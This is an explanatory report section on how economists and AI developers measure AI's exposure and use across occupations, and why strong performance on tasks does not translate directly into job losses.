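Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared older measures pair by pair. On average, one measure explained 11 percent of the variation in another. The median was 7 percent, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26. The closest match among individual scores, at 49 percent, was between Webb's AI score and his software score, which come from the same study. We would expect some disagreement, because measures of robots and routine manual work should pick out different jobs from measures of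 AI. But a ministry that used one score to decide which workers to retrain could have picked very different workers with another.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

The most famous earlier score comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), published a decade before *GPTs are GPTs*. The paper gave 702 occupations a probability of computerisation and estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk.

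Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstructed how Frey and Osborne arrived at their figure. Frey and Osborne met with machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford and used O*NET's descriptions to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, judging 37 of them automatable. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine job characteristics, including originality, persuasion and manual dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. They classed occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 as high risk and counted all the workers in them.

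The cut-off of 0.7 is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Coelli and Borland calculate that a cut-off of 0.5 would have put 64 percent of workers at high risk, and one of 0.9 only 31 percent. They also cite a study by Melanie Arntz and co-authors that combined Frey and Osborne's probabilities with a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and put the share at 9 percent. Coelli and Borland think this figure is low mainly because the survey data lump occupations into 39 broad groups.

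They also object to some of the original 2013 labels. Frey and Osborne labelled accountants and auditors as automatable, although much of the work involves interpreting information and interviewing staff. This objection looks weaker than it did in 2019, now that graders often prefer a model's work to a professional's on tasks that require interpretation. But Frey and Osborne also treated creative work as hard to automate, whereas the human raters for *GPTs are GPTs* put writers and authors among the most exposed occupations. Eloundou and colleagues found a weak *negative* relationship between their main scores and Frey and Osborne's, with other measures held constant.

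Coelli and Borland then compared the probabilities with changes in US employment in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. They tested whether high-risk occupations had done worse than the rest, rather than whether 47 percent of jobs had gone, because five years was too short for that and other things also affect employment. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk group and 10.9 percent elsewhere, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they used the full range of probabilities instead of the cut-off, they found a statistically significant relationship, but it explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in job growth.

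Even that mostly disappeared once they accounted for the distinction between routine and nonroutine work that Autor and colleagues had drawn in 2003. Employment in routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups (routine manual, nonroutine manual and nonroutine cognitive) each grew by 11 or 12 percent. Once an occupation's group was known, Frey and Osborne's probability added almost no information about its employment growth.

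Frey and Osborne's scores did slightly better in a longer comparison. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from a think tank critical of the estimate, covers 2013 to 2021 and reports a correlation of 0.26 in the direction Frey and Osborne would have expected, which means the scores explain about 7 percent of the variation. But the occupations at the two extremes moved in the opposite direction. The number of insurance underwriters, whom ITIF lists as the most at risk, rose by 16.4 percent, and the number of recreational therapists, listed as the safest, fell by 8.9 percent.

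In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel collected the occupations that well-known writings on automation gave as examples of jobs under threat. He compared their growth in 2008–18 with their growth in 1999–2009 and with official projections to 2029. Including the earlier period makes this a fairer test of a new technology's effect, because an occupation may have been shrinking for years before the technology arrived. He found little sign of a general acceleration in job loss.

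Frey replied to such criticism in the Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work*, writing that the study "wasn't even a prediction" but an estimate of what machines could technically do, and that it did not estimate the pace of job loss. The 2013 paper does include that caveat. But according to Coelli and Borland, the later journal version also includes the phrase "perhaps a decade or two" and describes high-probability occupations as likely to be replaced "relatively soon", so it is understandable that some readers took it for a forecast. If Frey's reading is right, changes in the number of underwriters can't refute the estimate, and governments couldn't have used it to decide when to act.

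### Blinder's offshorable jobs

Economists had earlier scored occupations for offshoring. In 2007 Alan Blinder rated American occupations by how easily employers could move the work abroad, and many people feared the loss of millions of office jobs. In 2019 the economist Adam Ozimek compared Blinder's scores with job growth in 414 occupations in *Overboard on Offshore Fears* and found no relationship.

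A press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) covers the 26 occupations that Blinder had rated "highly offshorable" and for which Ozimek had data. Over ten years, 15 of them added jobs and 11 lost jobs, and the 26 together lost fewer than 200,000. Data-entry work shrank, as expected, but the number of actuaries kept growing. Both kinds of work could be sent abroad electronically, so Blinder's scores may have correctly identified which jobs could be offshored but been useless for predicting which would be lost.

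### Can exposure scores predict unemployment?

All these checks count jobs, which Frank and colleagues argue can hide harm. If a firm dismisses ten clerks and hires ten people who are better with the new software, employment is unchanged but ten clerks are out of work. They therefore collected monthly records of benefit recipients, listed by last occupation, from every state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020.

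From these they calculated each occupation's unemployment risk, the chance that one of its workers is receiving benefits. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), which uses a similar measure, explains that it follows from Bayes' theorem:

risk = (occupation's share of the unemployed × state unemployment rate) / occupation's share of employment

For example, if clerks hold 10 percent of a state's jobs but make up 15 percent of its unemployed, and the unemployment rate is 4 percent, their risk is 0.15 × 0.04 / 0.10, or 6 percent.

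Individually, the scores explained little of the variation in risk across occupations, states and months. The best, by Arntz and co-authors, explained 10.7 percent, while Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1 percent. Combined in one model, the scores explained 29.1 percent. Frank and colleagues then built a baseline model without exposure scores, using the year, month, state, and each occupation's skills and education. It explained 57.9 percent of the variation, and adding the scores raised this to 76.2 percent. Frank and colleagues conclude that different scores capture different parts of AI's effect.

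This is the best result in favour of exposure scores from before 2022, but there are reasons to doubt that it would help a forecaster. The unemployment data distinguish only major occupation groups, of which the US classification has 23, and each score stays the same from year to year. With a dozen scores and so few groups, a model can nearly match each group's average unemployment, whatever the cause. Construction workers, for instance, may be out of work more often than teachers for reasons unrelated to AI. The controls for skills and education reduce this problem but probably don't remove it. Frank and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the unemployment.

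The combined model also predicts only in a limited sense. It did well on observations the researchers had held back, but these came from the same decade as the rest of the data. Somebody making a forecast in 2012 wouldn't have had most of the scores or known how to weight them. The right weights also changed over time. Occupations that used computers heavily were increasingly linked to unemployment until 2016, then less so, and by 2020 they had lower unemployment risk, perhaps because their workers could work from home during the pandemic.

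The combined scores gave a larger proportional improvement, about 59 percent, in explaining how much an occupation's required skills had changed. Skill change is closer to what the scores measure, because using AI to speed up a task may change a job without ending it.

### What a ranking leaves open

Nearly all these tests compare occupations with each other, so they can't measure the total effect on employment. If AI cut jobs by 10 percent in every occupation, a comparison of high-exposure and low-exposure occupations would find no difference, and the score would seem to have failed despite the job losses. If exposed occupations instead shrank by 5 percent while equally large unexposed ones grew by 5 percent, the score would look excellent, although the total number of jobs hadn't changed. Estimating job losses from a ranking requires assumptions about what employers will do, and Frey and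 Osborne's cut-off shows how much such an assumption can matter.

An exposure ranking also doesn't show when any effects will occur. Eloundou and colleagues say explicitly that they don't predict when firms will adopt language models. Their labels date from 2023, when they counted image abilities as extra software, and many tasks that needed additional tools then probably need none now. Repeating the ratings every year, as Frank and colleagues suggest, would show how fast exposure was rising, but not how long employers take to respond.

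Scores do seem to predict where people will *use* AI. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimate that the *GPTs are GPTs* scores have a correlation of about 0.67 with workers' reported adoption, far stronger than any link between the older scores and job growth. Researchers can also use scores to fix the list of exposed occupations before the employment figures come in, which makes it harder to select jobs afterward because they happened to decline.

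Manning, who also worked on *GPTs are GPTs*, now treats exposure as only the first step in finding workers who may need help. He and Aguirre combine it with savings, age, transferable skills and the number of suitable jobs nearby. The exposure score alone would put a well-paid analyst and a secretary with no savings in the same group. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers are better placed than the median to cope with losing a job. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, are in occupations whose workers are poorly placed to do so.

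## What do the usage indices published by AI developers measure?

Exposure scores estimate where AI could save time. Chatbot companies can record where people actually use it, because every request passes through their systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published statistics based on these records. The statistics cover real requests instead of test questions, so they bear more directly on job loss than benchmark scores do. But a conversation record usually doesn't show who was asking, what they did with the answer, or whether anyone would otherwise have been paid for the work.

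### How a conversation becomes a statistic

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, covers a million conversations from one week in December 2024. All came from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The sample excludes business accounts and the application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model.

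To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Clio, a tool that has Claude label the conversations and reports only totals. Claude first identified conversations that might involve an occupational task. O*NET lists nearly 20,000 tasks, too many to fit into a single prompt, so the researchers had Claude arrange them in a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones below them and the individual tasks at the bottom. Claude then matched each of these conversations to one task by choosing a branch at each level of the tree. The researchers dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. If several occupations shared a task, they divided its conversations equally among those occupations.

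A request to fix a broken Python script would therefore count towards a programming occupation, even if it came from a biologist or a student. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that many questions they matched to dietitians probably came from people planning their own meals. About 23 percent of the conversations that passed the first screen weren't for work, but the researchers kept them because most still resembled some occupational task. That is reasonable in a study of what people use Claude for, but a problem for forecasting job loss, because someone planning their own meals might never have paid a dietitian.

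Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2 percent of the conversations, though they make up about 4 percent of US employment. Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 percent of occupations, and for at least three quarters of the tasks in about 4 percent. For physical therapists, for example, the share was 25 percent, which included research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. A task counted as in use once it passed 15 conversations, so in these figures a task with 20 conversations counts the same as one with 20,000.

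### Automation and augmentation

Claude also sorted each conversation into one of five patterns.

| Pattern | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The user passes error messages back until the result works |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude refine a draft together |
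| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks for an explanation |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks Claude to check finished work |

In the first edition, 57 percent of conversations were classified as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. Handa and colleagues suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher, because users can rework Claude's answer after they leave the chat. These labels describe how a person worked with Claude and don't measure the effect on anyone's job. When a manager spends ten rounds refining a report with Claude, the conversation counts as augmentation even if she used to give such reports to an assistant. If a programmer hands over a tedious conversion job that nobody else would have done, that still counts as automation.

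### What changed between editions

eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* (2025) reports that the September 2025 edition covered countries, US states and businesses, and that coding was still the most common use. The business data came from the API. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added five measures by asking Claude questions about each transcript. They covered the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the use was for work, education or personal purposes.

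Anthropic made larger changes in the newest edition, from June 2026. Earlier editions each used a seven-day sample, but the company now samples conversations continuously and can follow use by the hour. Personal use of its chat products rises from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent on weekends, so a short sample's mix of work and personal use depends on which days it covers. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

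A new classifier sorts what each conversation produces into more than 30 categories, such as documents, explanations and apps. It identified an output in 93 percent of conversations in chat and in Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks. Knowing the type of output helps with early warning because a finished report can replace paid work more directly than an explanation can.

The output data also show how much the product affects the figures. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, which can carry out long tasks by itself, had a single human prompt. A user who switches from chat to Claude Code to produce the same blog post may therefore appear to have automated the work.

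The June edition also included a survey, which Anthropic linked to the usage records of about 9,700 respondents. The survey asked what share of their work AI could do on its own, both now and in a year. Nearly 60 percent gave a higher share for next year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within the year, slightly below the usual US rate of job loss. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60 percent.

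Respondents who delegated the most work to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Anthropic concedes that enthusiasts may simply delegate more, although the result hardly changed when the company accounted for how long people had used Claude. That adjustment can't correct for the survey reaching only people who use Claude regularly. A clerk whose employer replaced her with software built on the Claude API would not be in the sample unless she used Claude herself.

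Anthropic's index page gives June 26, 2026 as its last update, but the company has since published related studies, including one of its own staff. Another found that data analysis made up 33.7 percent of 207,049 sessions of research use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6 percent of their time on data analysis. The two figures are fairly close, but for most occupations the Index doesn't compare a task's share of AI use with its share of working time.

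### How observed exposure works

Observed exposure is Anthropic's attempt to turn usage data into a measure of displacement risk. It combines O*NET's task lists, usage data from the Index, and the theoretical exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 in a paper that found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

Anthropic first counts a task as covered if it is feasible according to the theoretical score and appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. It then gives fully automated use full weight and augmentation half weight. Finally, it averages the results across the occupation's tasks, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

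Suppose workers in an occupation spend 40 percent of their time on tasks that people fully automate with Claude, 20 percent on tasks that people do together with Claude, 20 percent on tasks that are feasible for AI but rarely appear in the data, and 20 percent on tasks AI can't do. The occupation's observed exposure is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, or 50 percent. If a language model alone could speed up all the tasks in the first three groups, the theoretical score with the same time weights would be 80 percent.

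Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives come second, largely because their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic. Data entry keyers are also near the top, at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero because their tasks appeared too rarely.

A task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most programmers still do it by hand, so the figure for programmers doesn't mean that AI does 75 percent of their work. The time weights are also uncertain, because O*NET doesn't record hours and Anthropic has to estimate them.

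There is some evidence that adding usage data helps. Each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure is associated with 0.6 points less job growth in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034, while the theoretical score alone shows no such relationship. But the relationship is weak, and it is with a forecast rather than actual job losses.

### What the gap might mean

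In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability, and expects observed exposure to rise towards the theoretical level as models improve and adoption spreads.

Part of the gap comes from the weighting. Augmentation gets half weight, so a score of 33 percent could mean that people use Claude on tasks that fill anywhere from 33 to 66 percent of working time. If people used Claude for every feasible task but always worked alongside it, observed exposure could never exceed 50 percent. The gap can close only if people also hand over whole tasks, so it doesn't measure adoption alone.

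Slow adoption probably explains another part of the gap between rated exposure and observed use. Anthropic mentions legal limits, the need for special software and the time people spend checking results as obstacles. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen Claude doing it. A language model could plausibly speed up the paperwork, but a pharmacy might have good reasons not to use one.

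The theoretical scores may also be too high for some tasks. They date from 2023, and the raters often disagreed. The usage data give the scores some support, since 97 percent of observed use falls on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible. But this shows only that people rarely use Claude for tasks rated infeasible, not that Claude could do the many tasks rated feasible for which nobody seems to use it.

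Anthropic also can't see work that people do with ChatGPT, Copilot or other companies' models. An occupation could have low observed exposure because its workers prefer another product. This may partly explain why survey respondents thought AI could do more of their work than their occupation's observed exposure suggested. But Anthropic points out that the survey reaches heavier users, and that not everyone in an occupation does all its tasks. The question was also about what AI *could* do, not what respondents used it for.

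These explanations lead to different forecasts. If adoption is slow, much of the disruption may still be to come. If the theoretical scores are too high, some of it may never happen. If people are using other companies' products, it may already have started. A government can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is true.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft measured

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of business use, covers ChatGPT Enterprise, a version that organisations buy for their staff. One advantage over Anthropic's Index is that many employers supply users' job titles. The researchers examined 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, each in its twenty-sixth week after adoption, and used an automated classifier to sort 8.7 million of them by task.

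The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose about fourfold among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025, so new customers account for about half of the growth. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. That could mean that junior staff are becoming more productive, or that AI can do much of the work employers used to hire them for. Message counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

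Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses older data, from 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, between January and September 2024. Half were a random sample, and half were conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched each conversation to every relevant work activity on a list of 332, rather than to a single task. These activities, such as responding to customer inquiries, are broader than tasks and are shared across occupations.

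They labelled the user's goal separately from the AI's action. If someone asks for help with a computer fault, the user's goal is to fix a computer, while Copilot's action is to advise on technology. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. An occupation's "applicability score" is

a = Σ w × c × s

where the sum covers the occupation's activities that make up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use. Here w is the activity's importance to the occupation, c the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, and s the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity with an importance of 0.3, a completion rate of 80 percent and a scope of 50 percent would add 0.12. The researchers calculate one score for user goals and another for AI actions, then average them.

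Media and communication workers scored highest, at 0.38. Computer occupations scored 0.29, and home health aides and nursing assistants 0.04. Tomlinson and colleagues caution that the scores are better read as comparisons between occupations than as absolute levels, because they depend heavily on the 0.05 percent cut-off. They also warn against assuming that an occupation with a high score for AI actions will lose jobs.

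In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied much the same method to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software. They estimate that 82 to 89 percent of its chat use is for work. They cite OpenAI's 2025 study of general ChatGPT users, in which the corresponding figure was 27 percent.

| | Handa and colleagues | Chatterji and colleagues | Tomlinson and colleagues | Counts and colleagues |
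|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude.ai | ChatGPT Enterprise | Bing Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Period | December 2024 | January 2024 to March 2026 | January to September 2024 | Mainly February 2026 |
| Main sample | 1 million conversations | 17.4 million messages | 200,000 conversations | 105,000 conversations for work activities |
| Left out | Business accounts, API | Personal accounts, API, other plans | Users outside the US | Use inside documents, schools, some European data |
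| Most common uses | Coding, then writing | Writing, communication, summarising information | Finding and communicating information | Information requests and editing |

### Where they disagree

The companies disagree about which jobs use AI most. Anthropic ranks computer programmers first, while Microsoft puts interpreters, translators and writers near the top and computer occupations somewhat lower. Much of this difference probably reflects who uses each product. Tomlinson and colleagues note that people use Claude more for coding and ChatGPT more for writing. Microsoft's Bing Copilot was a general chatbot attached to a search engine.

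The difference is greater for jobs with little office work. Bartenders score zero on Anthropic's observed exposure measure, but Microsoft gives food and beverage serving workers, the group that includes them, an average of 0.20, higher than the 0.17 it gives lawyers, judges and related workers. Microsoft's method counts general activities that many occupations share. Bartenders and travel agents both give customers information, for example, so bartenders can score above zero even if none of them use Copilot. Anthropic's method counts only use for an occupation's own tasks. Neither result is obviously wrong, but a government using Microsoft's list might offer retraining to waiters before paralegals, whose group scores 0.06.

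The findings on pay also differ. Handa and colleagues found that use peaked in occupations in the upper quarter of the wage range. Workers in the quarter with the highest observed exposure earn 47 percent more on average than those with none. Tomlinson and colleagues found hardly any relationship between applicability and wages (a correlation of 0.13). Part of the difference may be statistical, because Tomlinson and colleagues weighted occupations by the number of workers, which some earlier studies didn't do.

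Across occupations, Microsoft's scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the theoretical exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compared another exposure measure with ChatGPT use across 164 work activities and found a much weaker relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.22 for work messages in the second quarter of 2026 and about zero when personal messages were included. Exposure scores may separate office jobs from manual ones fairly well but give little idea of which office tasks people will bring to a chatbot.

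### Whose work is missing

Each company observes only its own customers, who aren't a random sample of workers. In Anthropic's survey, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, and only 12 percent were women. This matters for displacement because many of the American workers who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to cope with losing a job do clerical and administrative work.

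Handa and colleagues call their results an "imperfect snapshot" and hope that more companies will share data. Tomlinson and colleagues argue that their cut-off reduces the problem, because every activity above it counts equally, however often Copilot's users do it. The cut-off corrects for some differences in how often people use AI, but it can't make up for activities that hardly appear in the sample.

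Business use through the API is harder to measure and probably matters more for jobs. An employer replacing a call centre would probably have its software send each customer's question straight to a model, rather than have staff type questions into a chatbot. Anthropic's first edition left this traffic out, and the ChatGPT Enterprise study still leaves it out. Anthropic has since added requests that businesses send directly to its own API, which moved customer service representatives up to second place in observed exposure. The June edition defines this traffic as what Anthropic routes itself, so it would miss requests made through another company's cloud service.

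### Models that label their own conversations

All these studies depend on AI models to classify conversations. Handa and colleagues checked 150 of Claude's labels by hand and judged 86 percent of the labels for individual tasks acceptable, and 91 percent of those for automation and augmentation. These rates may overstate Claude's accuracy, because judging whether a label is acceptable is easier than choosing the same one independently. The checked conversations also came from users who had submitted feedback, and those users may not be typical.

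In Microsoft's stricter test, three researchers labelled conversations independently, and their agreement averaged about 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's agreement with them was about 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that many activities overlap so much that there is no clear right answer. This is a fair defence of the model, since the researchers also disagreed with one another, but it means that differences between similar activities may reflect arbitrary labelling choices.

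Errors matter most for rare tasks. If all one million conversations in Anthropic's first sample had passed the screen and 14 percent had been assigned to the wrong task, that would be 140,000 errors, an average of about seven per task. The threshold was only 15 conversations. Errors are also likely to be concentrated among tasks with similar wording, so some tasks could have reached the threshold with little or no real use.

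An outside attempt to repeat the analysis suggests that such estimates can change greatly with the data and methods used. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matched O*NET tasks to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It also found heavy use in programming, business and the arts. But only 0.4 percent of occupations had AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, a tenth of Anthropic's figure. The users, the model and the matching method all differed, so the comparison doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

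Changes in method also make trends harder to read. The augmentation share on Claude.ai was 57 percent in the first edition, 52 percent in November 2025 and 53 percent in February 2026. The last two figures come from PPC Land, a trade publication, which also reports that automation fell sharply in the API data between November and February. It attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. An official who saw only the headline number might have concluded that businesses were becoming less interested in automation.

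The definition of a feedback loop may also have shifted. In 2025, Handa and colleagues used the example of a user reporting error messages, and gave requests to improve a draft as an example of augmentation. In the June 2026 edition, the example of a feedback loop, which it counts as automation, is a user asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual. That looks more like augmentation under the 2025 definitions.

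Anthropic says it has to change its methods because its products are changing. It argues that chat transcripts no longer capture how people use AI now that Claude can work for hours by itself, and that classifying Claude's work will remain a "moving target". That is a good reason to update the Index, but a change between editions can't safely serve as a warning of economic disruption unless Anthropic also applies each new method to old conversations.

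### Statistics from a seller

The companies publishing these figures also sell the products, so they benefit if AI looks useful and widespread, and they may have less reason to draw attention to workers it replaces. Counts and colleagues describe tasks for which people rarely use Copilot as the "next frontier for enterprise AI adoption". Anthropic treats a similar gap between possible and actual use as a measure of how much further economic disruption might go.

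Commercial secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. For one part of their study, Chatterji and colleagues used only a random sample of the public companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise, to avoid revealing sensitive information about OpenAI's business. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were paid contractors on the study. Tomlinson and colleagues disclose that they all worked for Microsoft but say the views are their own.

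Anthropic and Microsoft publish much of their aggregated data, so other researchers can redo the later calculations, but they can't check the labels because the conversations remain private. The companies also publish some uncomfortable results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as it uses more AI agents. By August, these agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The study links AI use to hiring, which the Index can't do, but it covers one unusual company. A developer might also be happy to publish such a finding, since it suggests that its product works.

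Tomlinson and colleagues report that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has begun including Microsoft's applicability scores in its categories of AI exposure, although the scores are based on conversations from 2024.

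## Why does success at tasks not translate directly into lost jobs?

A model can do a task well without anyone losing a job. For jobs to be lost, the model first has to be reliable enough that checking its work costs less than doing the task by hand. The rest of the job has to keep up with the part that AI has sped up. The employer then has to reorganise so that it needs fewer people. Even then, if prices fall, customers may buy so much more that the firm still needs its staff.

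### Checking the work

On GDPval's figures, an expert who reviews everything a model produces can get only a few times faster, however good the model is. The expert saves more time if one check covers several steps in a row, which *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls a chain. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI drafts the report, a person has to check it, but the person still checks only the report if AI also finds the data and runs the analysis.

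However, errors build up along a chain of steps. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, a three-step chain succeeds 86 percent of the time and a ten-step chain only 60 percent. At 99 percent per step, the ten-step chain succeeds 90 percent of the time. A few points of extra reliability can therefore make a long chain worth using. In the model, better AI may change little until it passes a threshold, when firms reorganise abruptly.

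AI can also take over steps that people do better when those steps are part of a chain. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to run an analysis, but 40 to have AI run it and then check the result. If this were the only step, the analyst should do it. But if AI is already drafting the report, it can also run the analysis without a separate check. If this raises the chance of failure by 5 percentage points and a failure wastes 4 hours, the expected loss is 12 minutes. That is less than the 30 minutes the analyst would spend, so AI should do both steps.

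To test the idea, Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined the exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* with Anthropic's usage data. They used documented business processes and, separately, a language model to put the tasks in working order. AI use clustered in neighbouring steps more often than expected by chance. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those whose exposed steps were further apart had less AI use. These results fit the theory, although some of the clustering could come from errors in Claude's labelling, since neighbouring steps often have similar descriptions.

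Some work also needs a person to judge the result, even when AI can do the task. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) separates the labour of doing a task from the labour of judging the result. In its example, a 10 percent fall in the labour of doing tasks reduces total labour by 7.5 percent in one occupation and 5.7 percent in another, where judging takes up more of the work.

### When one weak task holds back the job

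In many jobs, good work on one task can't make up for bad work on another. Michael Kremer built this idea into a 1993 theory of production, which takes its name from the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to AI. The output of a job with n tasks is

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the quality of one task. The economist Alex Imas's post *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the model in plain terms. A worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it.

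Suppose a job has five tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. The worker spends 8 hours a week on each task, which gives every task a quality of 1 and the job an output of 1. A machine then takes over one task at the same quality, leaving the worker 10 hours for each of the other four. If quality rises in proportion to time, those four tasks each reach a quality of 1.25, and output rises to 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Output would still rise if the machine did its task only half as well as the worker. But if the machine's quality were 0.3, output would fall by 27 percent, even though the worker does the other four tasks better.

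The gain is so large because quality in the model keeps rising in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends 25 percent longer on a contract probably won't make it 25 percent better. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. When AI takes over part of a job, the worker's time on the remaining parts can become more valuable, and Gans and Goldfarb show that labour income can rise. They conclude that exposure indices, which add up tasks one at a time, will overstate displacement wherever tasks depend on one another this way.

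Jobs with few tasks are less protected from automation. Imas compares a management consultant, who analyses data, prepares slides, deals with clients and coordinates a team, with a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm has much more reason to pay for it when that is the last task that needs a worker than when nineteen others still do. The driver may therefore be at greater risk than the consultant, despite a lower exposure score.

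A reader commenting on the post suggests that firms may wait until AI can do nearly all of a complicated job and then automate the rest at once. Workers would become more and more valuable until they were suddenly unnecessary. If so, rising pay in an exposed occupation would be poor evidence that its jobs were safe, and employment figures would provide almost no warning.

### More code, but few more releases

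Software offers a good test of whether slow stages hold back fast ones, because programmers leave a record of each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, because many who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

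The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a pull request is a request for other developers to review changes and merge them into the project.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
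| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The tools together, including agents that work by themselves, raised commits by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. The release figure leaves out those agents, which can't publish a release directly, so comparing it with the 180 percent slightly exaggerates the gap. Without the agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, still several times the increase in releases.

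Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code coming from one stage and the human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below 1, even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount, because people still have to review the code, test it and decide when to release it. The 0.25 estimate comes from a highly simplified model, but the sharp drop from stage to stage can be seen without that model.

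The developers chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. To gauge how much this timing might matter, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23 percent more commits in the long run, compared with 109 percent more for those who adopted AI agents that work alongside the developer.

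The increase in new software also didn't bring more use. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings for each month's new apps stayed roughly level. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could have improved.

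Research on earlier tools found a similar gap. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, while quarterly code contributions had risen by only 3.6 percent.

Programmers could still lose their jobs. If customers don't want more software, an employer can use the saved time to produce the same amount with fewer people. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the study, recommends smaller teams as an obvious first step. The gap may also narrow, because newer agents help with pull requests as well as writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang expect larger gains in final output if AI takes over more of the later stages.

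### How firms reorganise

A firm usually fits AI into its existing jobs at first. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), based on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, found that many used AI to relieve bottlenecks that kept workers from the tasks they valued most. These were leading companies describing their own experiments, so other firms may behave differently. But where AI only clears a backlog, it can save many hours without making anyone redundant.

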